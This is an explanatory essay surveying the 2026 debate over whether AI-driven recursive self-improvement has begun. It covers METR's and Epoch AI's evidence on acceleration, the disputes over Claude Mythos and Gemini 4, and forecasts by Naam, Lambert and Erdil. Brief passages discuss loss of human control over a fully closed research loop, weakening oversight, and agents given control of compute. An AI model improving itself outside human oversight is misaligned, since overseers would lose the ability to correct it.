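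The last premise depends on what AI research consists of. The Decoder reports that Jack Clark calls most of it "meat and potatoes" engineering, such as making models bigger, fixing bugs and adjusting settings. He thinks models are already very good at this, although no AI has yet produced a new paradigm like the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Ball also concedes that models rarely come up with great research ideas, but he questions whether they need to, since a brilliant researcher with many automated juniors could test far more ideas than before. Linch makes a similar argument from AI's uneven abilities. In mid-2026 it could solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics but couldn't run a medium-sized internet business, so if it is speeding up AI research a great deal, that research must be more like mathematics than like running a business.

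Anthropic tested its models' judgment about the next step in research by giving them records of real projects, cut off just before the researcher made a mistake, and asking what to do next. According to mtslive's *6/4*, the Mythos model chose a better step than the researcher 64% of the time. Because the test used only cases where the researcher had gone wrong, it doesn't show that Mythos has better judgment than researchers in general. *6/4* also says that AI is still clearly worse than people at deciding which problems to pursue.

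None of this shows that the loop can go far without AI that matches top researchers. Ball points out that if computing power stays scarce, people will still have to argue about which research gets it, and this bargaining looks much harder to automate than coding. New paradigms may also have to come from people. The premise still holds because it concerns only the start of the takeoff, and faster engineering can speed up progress today even if the loop later stalls until a person has a new idea.

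How much a reader has to accept to conclude that the takeoff has begun depends on the criterion. Under the contribution criterion, it is enough that the loop exists. Under the speed-up criterion, the reader must also accept the acceleration and the claim about its cause. The four premises are not enough to satisfy the self-sustaining criterion.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accepts the evidence but does not say that the takeoff has begun. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of their scenario *AI 2027*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would choose a research team made up only of AIs over the best human team working without AI. They also describe the intelligence explosion as something that will happen in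 2027.

### Why the date matters

People who say takeoff has begun usually want others to act on it. Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to make later AI safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models about what can go wrong. He believes a slowdown that gave researchers an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if they used the time well.

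On this view, the useful time to prepare starts when AI is capable enough to study and ends when it is too powerful to correct. Waiting for AI to match top researchers would use up most of that time. Suppose a government needs eighteen months to set up inspections of AI companies, and superintelligence arrives a year after AI research is fully automated, which is longer than Davidson expected. The government would then have to start six months before full automation, while people were still doing part of the research. Linch adds that control weakens as staff hand more of the work to AI and oversee less of it. Linch also tells employees who want to object that their chance to do so is "rapidly closing".

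Ball thinks the public may miss the start of the takeoff. If automation only makes familiar products improve faster, Ball expects pundits to say that the promised revolution has once again failed to arrive.

The urgency doesn't depend on whether we say the takeoff has begun. Lifland and colleagues put the explosion in the future and still hurried to publish because they thought the matter urgent. Mowshowitz says a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 may allow, or if it has no fallback in case things take longer. Both positions rest on forecasts of what AI will do next.

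The label matters more when a rule depends on it. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, the biggest question in the debate about slowing down is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI. A law that applied "once recursive self-improvement begins" would already bind the companies under the contribution criterion. If the term meant full automation, the law might bind them too late to help.

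### Company leaders and outsiders

The most common reason to doubt these claims is that some of the people making them sell AI. Kahn reported that critics accused Altman of shameless hype within days of his essay. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) argues that many of Altman's statements sound more like "hustles" or "pitches" than attempts to think about the future.

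Amodei's position is more complicated because he was asking the industry to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside every leading laboratory, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Karpf thinks these measures would all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead in the race and already followed the testing practices Amodei wanted to make compulsory. Amodei anticipated this charge, writing that Anthropic had warned of AI's risks for years, even when people called the warnings hype or an attempt to capture regulators.

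Anthropic has also made a version of the claim in the document it filed for its share sale. It said that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #193*. This carries more weight than a blog post because investors can sue over misleading statements in such filings, but the claim would also appeal to people hoping to profit from AI.

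Defenders can reply that people who don't run AI companies reached similar conclusions in 2026, including Ball in February. In November, Cotra interpreted METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Despite warning readers about the share sale and the missing evidence, invertedpassion concluded that a crude form of the loop is operating. Lifland and colleagues called the acceleration "very unexpected" and moved their forecasts earlier because of it, so they were not just repeating what they already believed.

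These outsiders do more to rebut the charge of self-interest than to provide independent evidence. Those who wrote in November all relied on METR's report, so their agreement adds little to it. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR in turn relied on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. Chan and Huamani note that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Karpf quotes a harsher critic, SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has over it. Ball, who wrote before the report existed, asked readers to assume that laboratory staff were telling the truth about how much of their code AI writes.

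The public version also omits the evidence METR found most useful. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic removed it, supposedly because it might help other companies develop similar techniques. Linch, who wants governments to consider a pause, asks them to make AI companies disclose the pivotal redacted information.

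## The case that it has not begun or cannot yet be called

Few skeptics deny that AI already helps to build AI. Some doubt that it helps enough for the process to sustain itself. Others reserve the word "takeoff" for a process that no longer needs people, or expect full automation much later than the AI companies do.

### Faster research without a takeoff

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest essay for Noahpinion, the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) argued that, on the best current data, even a fully autonomous loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone cause a runaway explosion.

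The strength of the loop is how much of each gain comes back as further gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives one formal threshold, which is met when a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1% while the stock of chips stays fixed. If Naam's figure works like Burtsev's reproduction number, where the threshold is one, today's loop has a strength between 0.1 and 0.2. A first gain of 10% would then grow to between 11.1% and 12.5% and stop there.

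Noah Smith, who runs Noahpinion, summarizes Naam's reasoning in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Data from OpenAI show that AI can automate only short stretches of the research process. Research also gets harder as it advances, so each increase in AI's ability should speed it up less than the one before. Faster progress therefore takes exponentially more chips and money. As of September 2026, Naam saw no sign that progress was accelerating. In October, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he also doubted that companies could compensate by running huge numbers of agents in parallel.

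Naam also suggests that companies may need better AI just to maintain their present pace, which would explain how AI could do a lot of research without visibly accelerating progress. Suppose each year's progress takes three times as much research work as the last. A laboratory whose AI triples its staff's output would then advance as fast as it did the year before. Its researchers could truthfully report that AI had made them three times as productive, which is the kind of evidence Altman cited, while a chart of its models' abilities showed no change of slope. Without AI, the laboratory's progress would have slowed to a third of that pace. Naam still expects "incredibly rapid AI progress by the standards of nearly any other technology".

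An acceleration that extra chips can't explain would be the simplest evidence against Naam. METR reported one at Anthropic six weeks after his essay, so his claim that there was no sign of acceleration now looks wrong for at least one company. His estimate of the loop's strength is harder to refute, since a single doubling of the pace would also fit it. It would count against his estimate if each new model sped up work on its successor by more than the previous model did, after allowing for any growth in computing power. Naam says the field needs better data and that he could well be the next forecaster to underestimate AI.

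The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had reached a similar conclusion in March 2026 from his experience of training language models. In *Lossy self-improvement*, on his site Interconnects, he argues that a runaway loop requires models to keep producing better models, each improvement to be larger than the last, and friction not to build up as the loop runs. He thinks friction keeps all three conditions from being met. He expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect, even though AI will be at the center of the work.

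The first source of friction is that AI can automate only a narrow part of research. An agent can already lower a model's error on a test set by trying one change after another, because it has a single number to improve. A leading model has to do well on many measures, and a lower test error doesn't guarantee that people will find it more useful. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful product, Lambert reckons that over 90% of the challenge lies in the last 1–3% of performance. When he was a doctoral student, between 2017 and 2022, there was similarly immense excitement about AutoML, software that searches for better model designs and settings, but it never changed his job.

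Lambert's second source of friction is diminishing returns from adding more agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can get more out of thirty or forty, but few could come up with 300 tasks a day. He expects AI managers to run into the same problem soon enough, partly because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions.

He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture about how much faster a job gets when many processors share it. If a tenth of a project can't be divided among agents and the rest divides perfectly, no number of agents can finish it ten times as fast as one would. Ten agents finish it 5.3 times as fast, a hundred 9.2 times, and a thousand 9.9 times.

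A speedup of nearly ten times would still be huge, though, and the law only limits what a laboratory gains from *more* agents. Better agents could shrink the part of the work that can't be divided among them. Lambert's conclusion therefore holds only if AI won't soon take over or speed up that part. His candidates for it are the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments.

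The last source of friction is that people decide who gets the chips. Lambert thinks companies may let AI run small optimizations, which cost less than $1 million a day, but are unlikely to hand over billions of dollars of computing power without supervision. He concedes that this friction isn't substantial, and a company could remove it more easily than the others, by changing its mind.

Lambert doesn't take a burst of rapid progress as evidence against his view, because the bottom of every S-shaped curve feels like an exponential. Language models have already had one burst from increased size, around GPT-4 in 2023, and another by 2025 from reasoning at length before answering. He expected a third in 2026 from better tools and workflows. He thinks AI will automate engineering and then the smaller experiments, but that the next stage would need thousands of well-coordinated agents, or models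 that can invent a new paradigm by themselves.

Lambert still held this view in September. In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) expects the cycle of designing and testing experiments to become ten times faster soon, but not the forming of hypotheses. He also warns against mistaking the output of thousands of agents, which a company can get by buying more chips, for the result of recursive self-improvement. "Foundational, imagination-based" breakthroughs by AI would change his mind. Presumably, so would a series of doublings in the pace of progress, each arriving sooner than the last, but a single doubling wouldn't, because progress would still be linear afterwards, only faster.

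The best evidence against Lambert comes from mathematics. In an essay that Smith quotes, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that in 2023 language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research is surprisingly similar to mathematics, because researchers can check the answers and give a model thousands of rounds of practice. Lambert regards mathematics as an exception and thinks current methods generalize much less well to fields where people can only partly check the answers.

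Both descriptions fit some of AI research. A laboratory can test a small change to a training method on a small model and quickly get a clear answer. It costs more to find out whether a new approach will still work in the laboratory's largest model. Patel's comparison is strongest for the first kind of question, while Lambert's prediction depends on the second kind limiting progress.

### A loop that runs without people

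*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reserves the term recursive self-improvement for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. "We are not there yet", the company wrote, adding that the outcome was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Anthropic evidently considered this consistent with its report, on the same page, that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025.

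OpenAI makes a similar distinction. In *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, it said that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An intern usually works on problems that somebody else has chosen, and that person also judges the results. OpenAI's own target date for a system that could take over that person's role was therefore still a year and a half away.

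The journalists Timothy Lee and Derek Thompson use the term recursive self-improvement in the same strict sense in *The five most important debates in AI right now* (2026), where they ask whether it will come in 2027.

A good reason to prefer the strict definition is that people are both the main constraint on the speed of the process and the main means of controlling it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task. Humans would keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalize. Narayanan welcomes this bottleneck because a process with enough points of human oversight can stay under control even as AI improves. A fully closed loop could end that control, so Narayanan would rather regulate closed loops than limit computing power or a system's intelligence.

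Narayanan also argues that handing tasks to AI, automating a whole process and making faster progress are separate achievements, and that none implies the next. The precedent is software engineering, where many people had hoped or feared a year earlier that output would explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, but they still need engineers and ship software only moderately faster, and it remains unclear whether users are better off. Narayanan also discusses Anthropic's chart of its own work, in which the highest level of automation was still at 0%.

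The threshold would be crossed if a company produced a better model without any person choosing the experiments or deciding which results to keep. Observing this would show that the threshold had been crossed, though no observation can refute the definition that sets it. Even then, a takeoff in the classic sense might not follow. Naam's calculation describes a loop that runs by itself but is too weak to sustain acceleration. In Tadepalli's model, by contrast, progress can keep accelerating while people still do some of the work. Full autonomy is therefore a poor marker for acceleration, which could come earlier or not at all, though it is a sensible marker for the loss of human control.

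### Erdil's longer timeline

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil gave these estimates on Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), in a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who puts the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%.

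Erdil traces most of the difference to one idea, the software-only singularity, in which the feedback loop runs on a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed supply of data that doesn't come from AI. To produce an explosion, the loop has to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement, so that something like ten years of progress happens in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give this high credence, and estimates a 10–20% chance that it happens within three years.

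The existing evidence bears only indirectly on Erdil's idea, because no leading laboratory has had to work with a fixed stock of chips. The laboratories' models have improved while computing power grew quickly, so the record doesn't directly show what would have happened without that growth. If a laboratory's progress kept accelerating after its stock of chips stopped growing, that would be strong evidence against the idea.

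Kokotajlo's case depends on companies fully automating AI research, which he thinks is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027. He thinks progress will then probably accelerate a lot, and that AI's remaining weaknesses, such as how much data it needs to learn something, would disappear fairly quickly. Erdil mainly doubts the acceleration, since even complete automation doesn't guarantee such a long run of improvement from the same chips.

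In the April 2025 podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu expected AGI in 2045 or later and did not find an intelligence explosion plausible. But nineteen months later, Erdil gave it about one chance in five before 2029. Erdil also expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

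Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities are not hugely different and that either one justifies serious planning. Events may not clearly show who was right. If someone who trusts the two forecasters equally takes Kokotajlo's figure to be exactly 50%, and 2029 arrives without an explosion, they should then favor Erdil's forecast by only about 62% to 38%.

### Facts, words and the evidence of November

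Much of the dispute with people who say that takeoff has begun is about what "takeoff" means. When Altman writes of a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement and Naam writes that AI is already helping to improve itself, they describe the same situation. Anthropic wrote "we are not there yet", but four months later its co-founder Clark (2026) commented in *Import AI 477* that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". Both statements can be true, because Clark meant a period in which AI starts to work at the frontier of science and the company meant a self-improvement loop that needs no people.

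Naam also argues only against a sudden explosion, and Lambert only against a *fast* takeoff. Lambert expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years, and thinks AI might soon be able to replace most remote workers, which is AGI in the everyday sense. A reader who uses Christiano's test could accept all of these predictions and conclude that a slow takeoff may be starting.

The factual disagreements are about whether AI has already sped up capability gains, and whether that speed-up will lead to further speed-ups. METR's November 5 report bears mainly on the first question. Both of Naam's essays and Lambert's September update came out before the report. Patel released the conversation with Erdil three weeks after it, so the 20% estimate could have been made with knowledge of METR's findings.

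The most defensible skeptical position may now be that of the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who wrote in mid-November. Smith reports that they accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also fit an economic model to the data and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They therefore disagree with Naam's claim that there is no acceleration, but share his reason for expecting no runaway acceleration.

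Others question how much METR's report can establish. Smith points out that it relies on private data and on Anthropic's own capability index rather than the better-known public one from the research group Epoch AI, so readers have to guess how much to trust it. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report shortly before a share sale that aimed to value the company at $1.4 trillion.

Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 but concedes part of the skeptics' case. One reader objected that AI did nothing so impressive in their own daily work. Patel replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that current models do lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, and that it is naive to think they could already automate all white-collar work.

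Narayanan thinks it may be too early to judge. People notice at once when they become more productive, but they can tell whether a field has made real progress only in retrospect. By most measures, science as a whole has been slowing down even as individual scientists produce more, and AI could worsen the slowdown if everybody consults similar models and ends up with similar ideas. Narayanan suspects it is too soon to know whether this will hurt the companies now handing their research to AI.

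## Whether AI capabilities are improving faster than before

Naam saw no sign in September 2026 that AI progress was accelerating, but in November Garicano and Imas accepted that it had accelerated. Deciding who is right requires a measure of ability that stays useful for years as the models change. Most benchmarks don't last that long, because a test that every model fails one year may be too easy for all of them two years later.

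### How a benchmark index works

Researchers get around this problem by combining many tests into one index. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from dozens of benchmarks. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their own versions. The method behind such an index is item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that, for any model and any question,

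chance of a correct answer = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −2 becomes 12%. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this formula to individual mathematics questions, and the ECI treats whole benchmarks similarly. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit all the results at once, so nobody has to rank the tests by hand.

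Suppose two tests both have a discrimination of 1, but the easy one has a difficulty of 0 and the hard one a difficulty of 3.

| Model's ability | Score on the easy test | Score on the hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 88% | 27% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 95% |

Ability rises by 2 at every step, but scores on the easy test almost stop rising, while the gains on the hard test double and then halve. A single benchmark can therefore make progress appear to speed up or slow down when its pace hasn't changed.

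The formula also makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. A model that scored 27% on the hard test gets the same ability, 2, as one that scored 88% on the easy test. This works as long as enough other models took both tests to show how much harder one is than the other. Epoch then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

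### Why a change of slope is hard to establish

One good measurement can establish a high score, but a claim of acceleration compares two rates of improvement. Each rate depends on a difference between scores, where small errors matter much more. Suppose an index really rises by 15 points a year and two models come out two months apart, so the true gain is 2.5 points. If the older model's score is 2 points too low and the newer one's is 2 points too high, the measured gain is 6.5 points, or 39 a year, and progress seems to have become 2.6 times as fast. With a full year between the models, the same errors would give a gain of 19 points instead of 15. Even a real doubling in the rate of progress is therefore hard to tell from noise until several more models have come out.

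Release dates also make the rate of progress harder to measure. If a company holds back a finished model for three months and then releases the next one on schedule, its progress appears to slow down and then speed up, even though the pace of its research didn't change.

Whether AI progress appears to be speeding up also depends on the scale. A time horizon that doubles every seven months curves upward on a chart marked in hours, but forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart, where every doubling takes up the same space. By convention, researchers usually treat the straight line as steady progress and look for a bend in it. Equal gains on an index may not be equal improvements either, since ten points near the top may not be as big an improvement as ten points near the bottom.

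### A faster trend since 2024

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for such a bend in four measures. Two already existed, the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate. Epoch built the third from mathematics benchmarks ranging from competition problems to FrontierMath's research-level questions. The fourth used WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine learning problems.

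The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. Several of the curves make no distinction between reasoning models and other models, while one includes a separate trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Curve | What it implies about the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | Constant |
| Two straight lines | One constant pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
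| Line with at most one bend | Changes once, at whatever date fits best, or not at all |
| Log-augmented line | Keeps rising, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite at a fixed date |

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted data that had not been used to fit them. For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later ones. They repeated this, adding one model at a time, until the data ran out, a procedure called expanding-window cross-validation. They had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cut-off.

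They also prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a new record, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third recorded the best score available on each day. The fourth drew straight lines between records, so that several releases close together would not look like a burst of progress. The main conclusions held in all four. The researchers also removed single observations, or a tenth of the data at a time, to see whether a different curve would fit best.

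Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. On those three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted scores best. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump, and their scores then rose roughly two to three times as fast as those of other models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line for all models predicted best.

Two straight lines describe a single change of pace, whereas self-sustaining acceleration should look more like the exponential or hyperbolic curve, which keeps getting steeper. Epoch couldn't rule out these curves, because several of the curved alternatives predicted individual measures almost as well as the two lines did. The two-line fit also benefited from hindsight, since people already knew by 2026 that the arrival of reasoning models was the natural place to divide the data.

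The study is good evidence that progress sped up, but it gives little reason to think that AI was the cause. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Anthropic dates the arrival of agents that could edit whole files to 2025, so AI could do only a small part of the work of building AI when progress sped up. Epoch points instead to several changes that companies made within a few months. They used more computing power on each answer, had models write out their reasoning, and relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and gets a reward for good answers.

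Even the start date of the faster trend is uncertain. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a spring 2026 essay, says that Epoch puts it in early 2024, several months before o1. Todd notes that people were saying at the time that the older way of improving models had hit a wall.

The test conditions may explain the WeirdML result. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not concentrated their training on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in the rate of progress hard to detect. The exception still deserves some weight, because a takeoff depends on how good AI becomes at AI research, and WeirdML consists entirely of machine learning problems.

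The other measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. An acceleration only in programming could still matter a great deal for a takeoff, because so much of AI research is programming, but it would be weak evidence of how fast AI is learning to choose research problems.

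### The time-horizon trend

METR's measure has an advantage over an index because its unit, task length, means something outside the test. The researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. They originally found that this time horizon doubled every seven months. In early 2026 they published a revised version that added longer tasks and removed some flawed older ones. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the estimated rate of recent progress is much higher in the revised version.

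| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 and 2025 | about 4 months | 8 times |
| 2025 only | about 3 months | 16 times |

The 2025-only figure comes from few models and a short period, so the difference between three months and four means little. It is harder to dismiss the gap between four months and seven, especially as the ECI also began rising roughly twice as fast.

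According to Todd, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete 14-hour tasks with 50% reliability and one-hour tasks with 80% reliability. The 14-hour figure was slightly above the trend but well within the margin of error, and the one-hour figure was on the trend or just below it.

Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed the same split between the 50% and 80% horizons, which had previously risen together. One commenter thought the 80% horizon had stagnated after GPT-4, risen quickly as companies expanded reinforcement learning, and then returned to its old slope after o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of early 2025. Others suspected that noise had inflated the newest 50% estimates, and one commenter said that some METR staff thought so too. If they are right, part of the apparent acceleration in 2025 came from noise in the measurements.

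The task suite is also limited to software work, which AI companies try especially hard to make their models better at, and its tasks are tidier than most of what researchers do. The longest task takes a person 30 hours. If a model can do most of the suite, its time horizon is beyond the suite's upper end, and METR can't tell how far beyond without longer tasks. The suite is therefore least informative about the strongest models, which matter most for detecting an acceleration in 2026.

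The acceleration that METR measured could also fade without anything going wrong. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of the computing budget. While a new method uses only a little computing power, a company can expand its use much faster than the budget as a whole. For example, if reinforcement learning starts with 1% of a fixed budget and grows tenfold each year, it will use the entire budget after two years. After that, it can grow only as fast as the company buys chips.

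Such a burst can have a lasting effect even if it ends. If time horizons double every three and a half months for two years, they end up about ten times longer than they would have at the old rate. That is equivalent to two extra years of ordinary progress, and it could happen even if AI did none of the research.

### The debate over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. On the company's own version of the ECI, capabilities improved about as much in those two months as in the previous six. Todd concluded that it was too early to tell whether this was the start of an acceleration caused by AI.

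Anthropic calculated the slope of its index before and after two possible turning points, and the size of the speed-up depended on which one it used. With the turning point at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. With the turning point at the next model, Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. Both calculations used the same scores, but the later turning point made the new slope depend almost entirely on Mythos.

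Mythos also looked less remarkable beside models from other companies. An outside estimate put it on the existing trend of Epoch's index, and Todd guessed that Epoch's tests gave more weight to mathematics, while Anthropic's gave more to coding and agents. A reader replied that the estimate was Naam's conversion of Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale, so both charts rested on the same measurements. If so, the important difference was which models each chart compared Mythos with. Mythos stood out against Anthropic's earlier models but was ordinary for the industry, as one would expect from a company that had been behind and was catching up.

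The conversion was also uncertain. Todd had heard that Anthropic set its scale using a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet than the one Epoch used, which made Anthropic's scores too high. He thought correcting for this would bring Mythos even closer to the trend.

Todd considered four explanations for the jump:

- **Chance or catching up.** One model says little about a trend, and Anthropic had previously lagged on Epoch's index.
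- **A larger training run.** Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large. Anthropic couldn't keep increasing its training compute that quickly.
- **General skills for long tasks.** A model that learns to plan and to correct its own mistakes might move quickly from tasks of several weeks to tasks of several months.
- **Faster research.** AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that the company now progressed three times as fast.

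Todd thought chance and the larger training run were the most plausible explanations. A commenter objected to the idea about general skills, pointing out that a junior programmer who can build a major feature in a few weeks still can't direct a million-line project over several years. The comparison shows that success on projects of one length need not carry over to longer ones, but it isn't conclusive, since companies can train a model on far more long projects than any person could attempt.

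Faster research was the only one of the four explanations that would have made Mythos evidence of a takeoff, and the estimates didn't support it. Todd thought AI had probably raised Anthropic's overall pace by a factor of about 1.2, well short of three. Anthropic's own estimate of its staff's productivity gain was much higher, but it still implied that the overall pace had less than doubled. Anthropic also said that the gains it could identify came from human research. It had interviewed the people responsible to confirm this, but it kept the details of their advance secret, so outsiders couldn't check much of the claim.

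Todd listed five things to watch over the following three months. One was the time horizon of Mythos at 80% reliability, which Todd predicted would be about six hours. The others were whether the next one or two big models also beat the ECI trend, whether Anthropic's revenue kept growing faster than OpenAI's, whether anyone produced better estimates of how much AI helps researchers, and whether computing power kept getting more expensive.

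Anthropic announced its next model, Opus 4.7, nine days after Mythos, and its score on the company's index fit the earlier trend, which suggests that progress had not accelerated. This is weak evidence, though, because most of the work on Opus 4.7 must have come before Mythos could help much, and the model belonged to a cheaper class.

By November the evidence had shifted. METR's report put the speed-up at Anthropic at 1.9 times on the same index, close to the lower of the two April figures and far from the higher. The report also gave the better estimate of how much AI helps that Todd had asked for. Revenue kept rising quickly too. Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion a year by July.

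Todd's preferred explanations may still be right about Mythos itself. An unusually large training run could have produced the jump in April even if AI caused most of the faster progress later in the year. But METR's estimate is evidence against the view that the jump was an outlier and Anthropic would return to its old pace.

### Steady progress at Google DeepMind

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the research, with people still involved, which is consistent with programmers' reports that AI makes them much faster.

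*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an October 2026 article from the news site Decrypt, reported that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate for about two years. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organizational investment. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

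Argon was also a large step by outside measures. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Artificial Analysis gave the model 53 points on its own index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. But part of the apparent leap came from the gap in Google's release schedule. Google had not released a model above its cheaper Flash class for more than seven months, and Argon was only 12 points ahead of the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash.

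Google's explanation of Argon's score is plausible, since more computing power had produced above-trend models before. But it is hard to check, because Google would need to estimate how well Argon would have scored with the usual amount.

In late November, by contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he credited it with both better models and faster releases, but did not claim that the process ran on its own.

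The statement and the October report can both be true. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, so Kavukcuoglu was partly describing work that came after Argon. AI can also be a major factor in gains that are no faster than before, as in Naam's example of a laboratory that needs ever more research to keep its pace. The four models also offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, so they don't amount to four steps forward in ability. A company can release variants of one design quickly while its best score rises no faster than before.

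If the two accounts do conflict, the October report is better evidence about pace, because it is based on a measured trend and Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the speed-up. Google may also have reasons to emphasize self-improvement in the financial press, where it makes a laboratory sound competitive, but not to emphasize rapid acceleration in a safety report, where it would prompt demands for stronger safeguards.

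On the company's podcast, Kavukcuoglu was more specific about what has changed. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, reported that agents now control part of the laboratory's computing power and decide which experiments to run for the next Gemini model. Google has not disclosed what share they control, and Kavukcuoglu said that full recursive self-improvement was still far away. Agents that choose experiments could ease one of the constraints that better coding does not remove. Google could show whether the agents have done so by extending its October index to the later Gemini 4 models and reporting how much computing power went into each.

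## How much of AI research AI now does

Anthropic and OpenAI have published more figures than Google on research automation, the share of AI research and development work that AI systems do. Even one company's figures can vary widely depending on what it measures. Anthropic has reported 26% for work that AI leads and more than 80% for lines of code.

AI has taken over much more of the work of coding and running experiments than of deciding which ideas to test and judging the results. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them, and analyzing the results. Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if it saw easy problems first. The researcher has to decide whether the idea deserves computing power, plan a comparison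 with a model trained in the usual order, write the code, keep the training run from failing, and judge whether any difference in scores is real.

### Writing code

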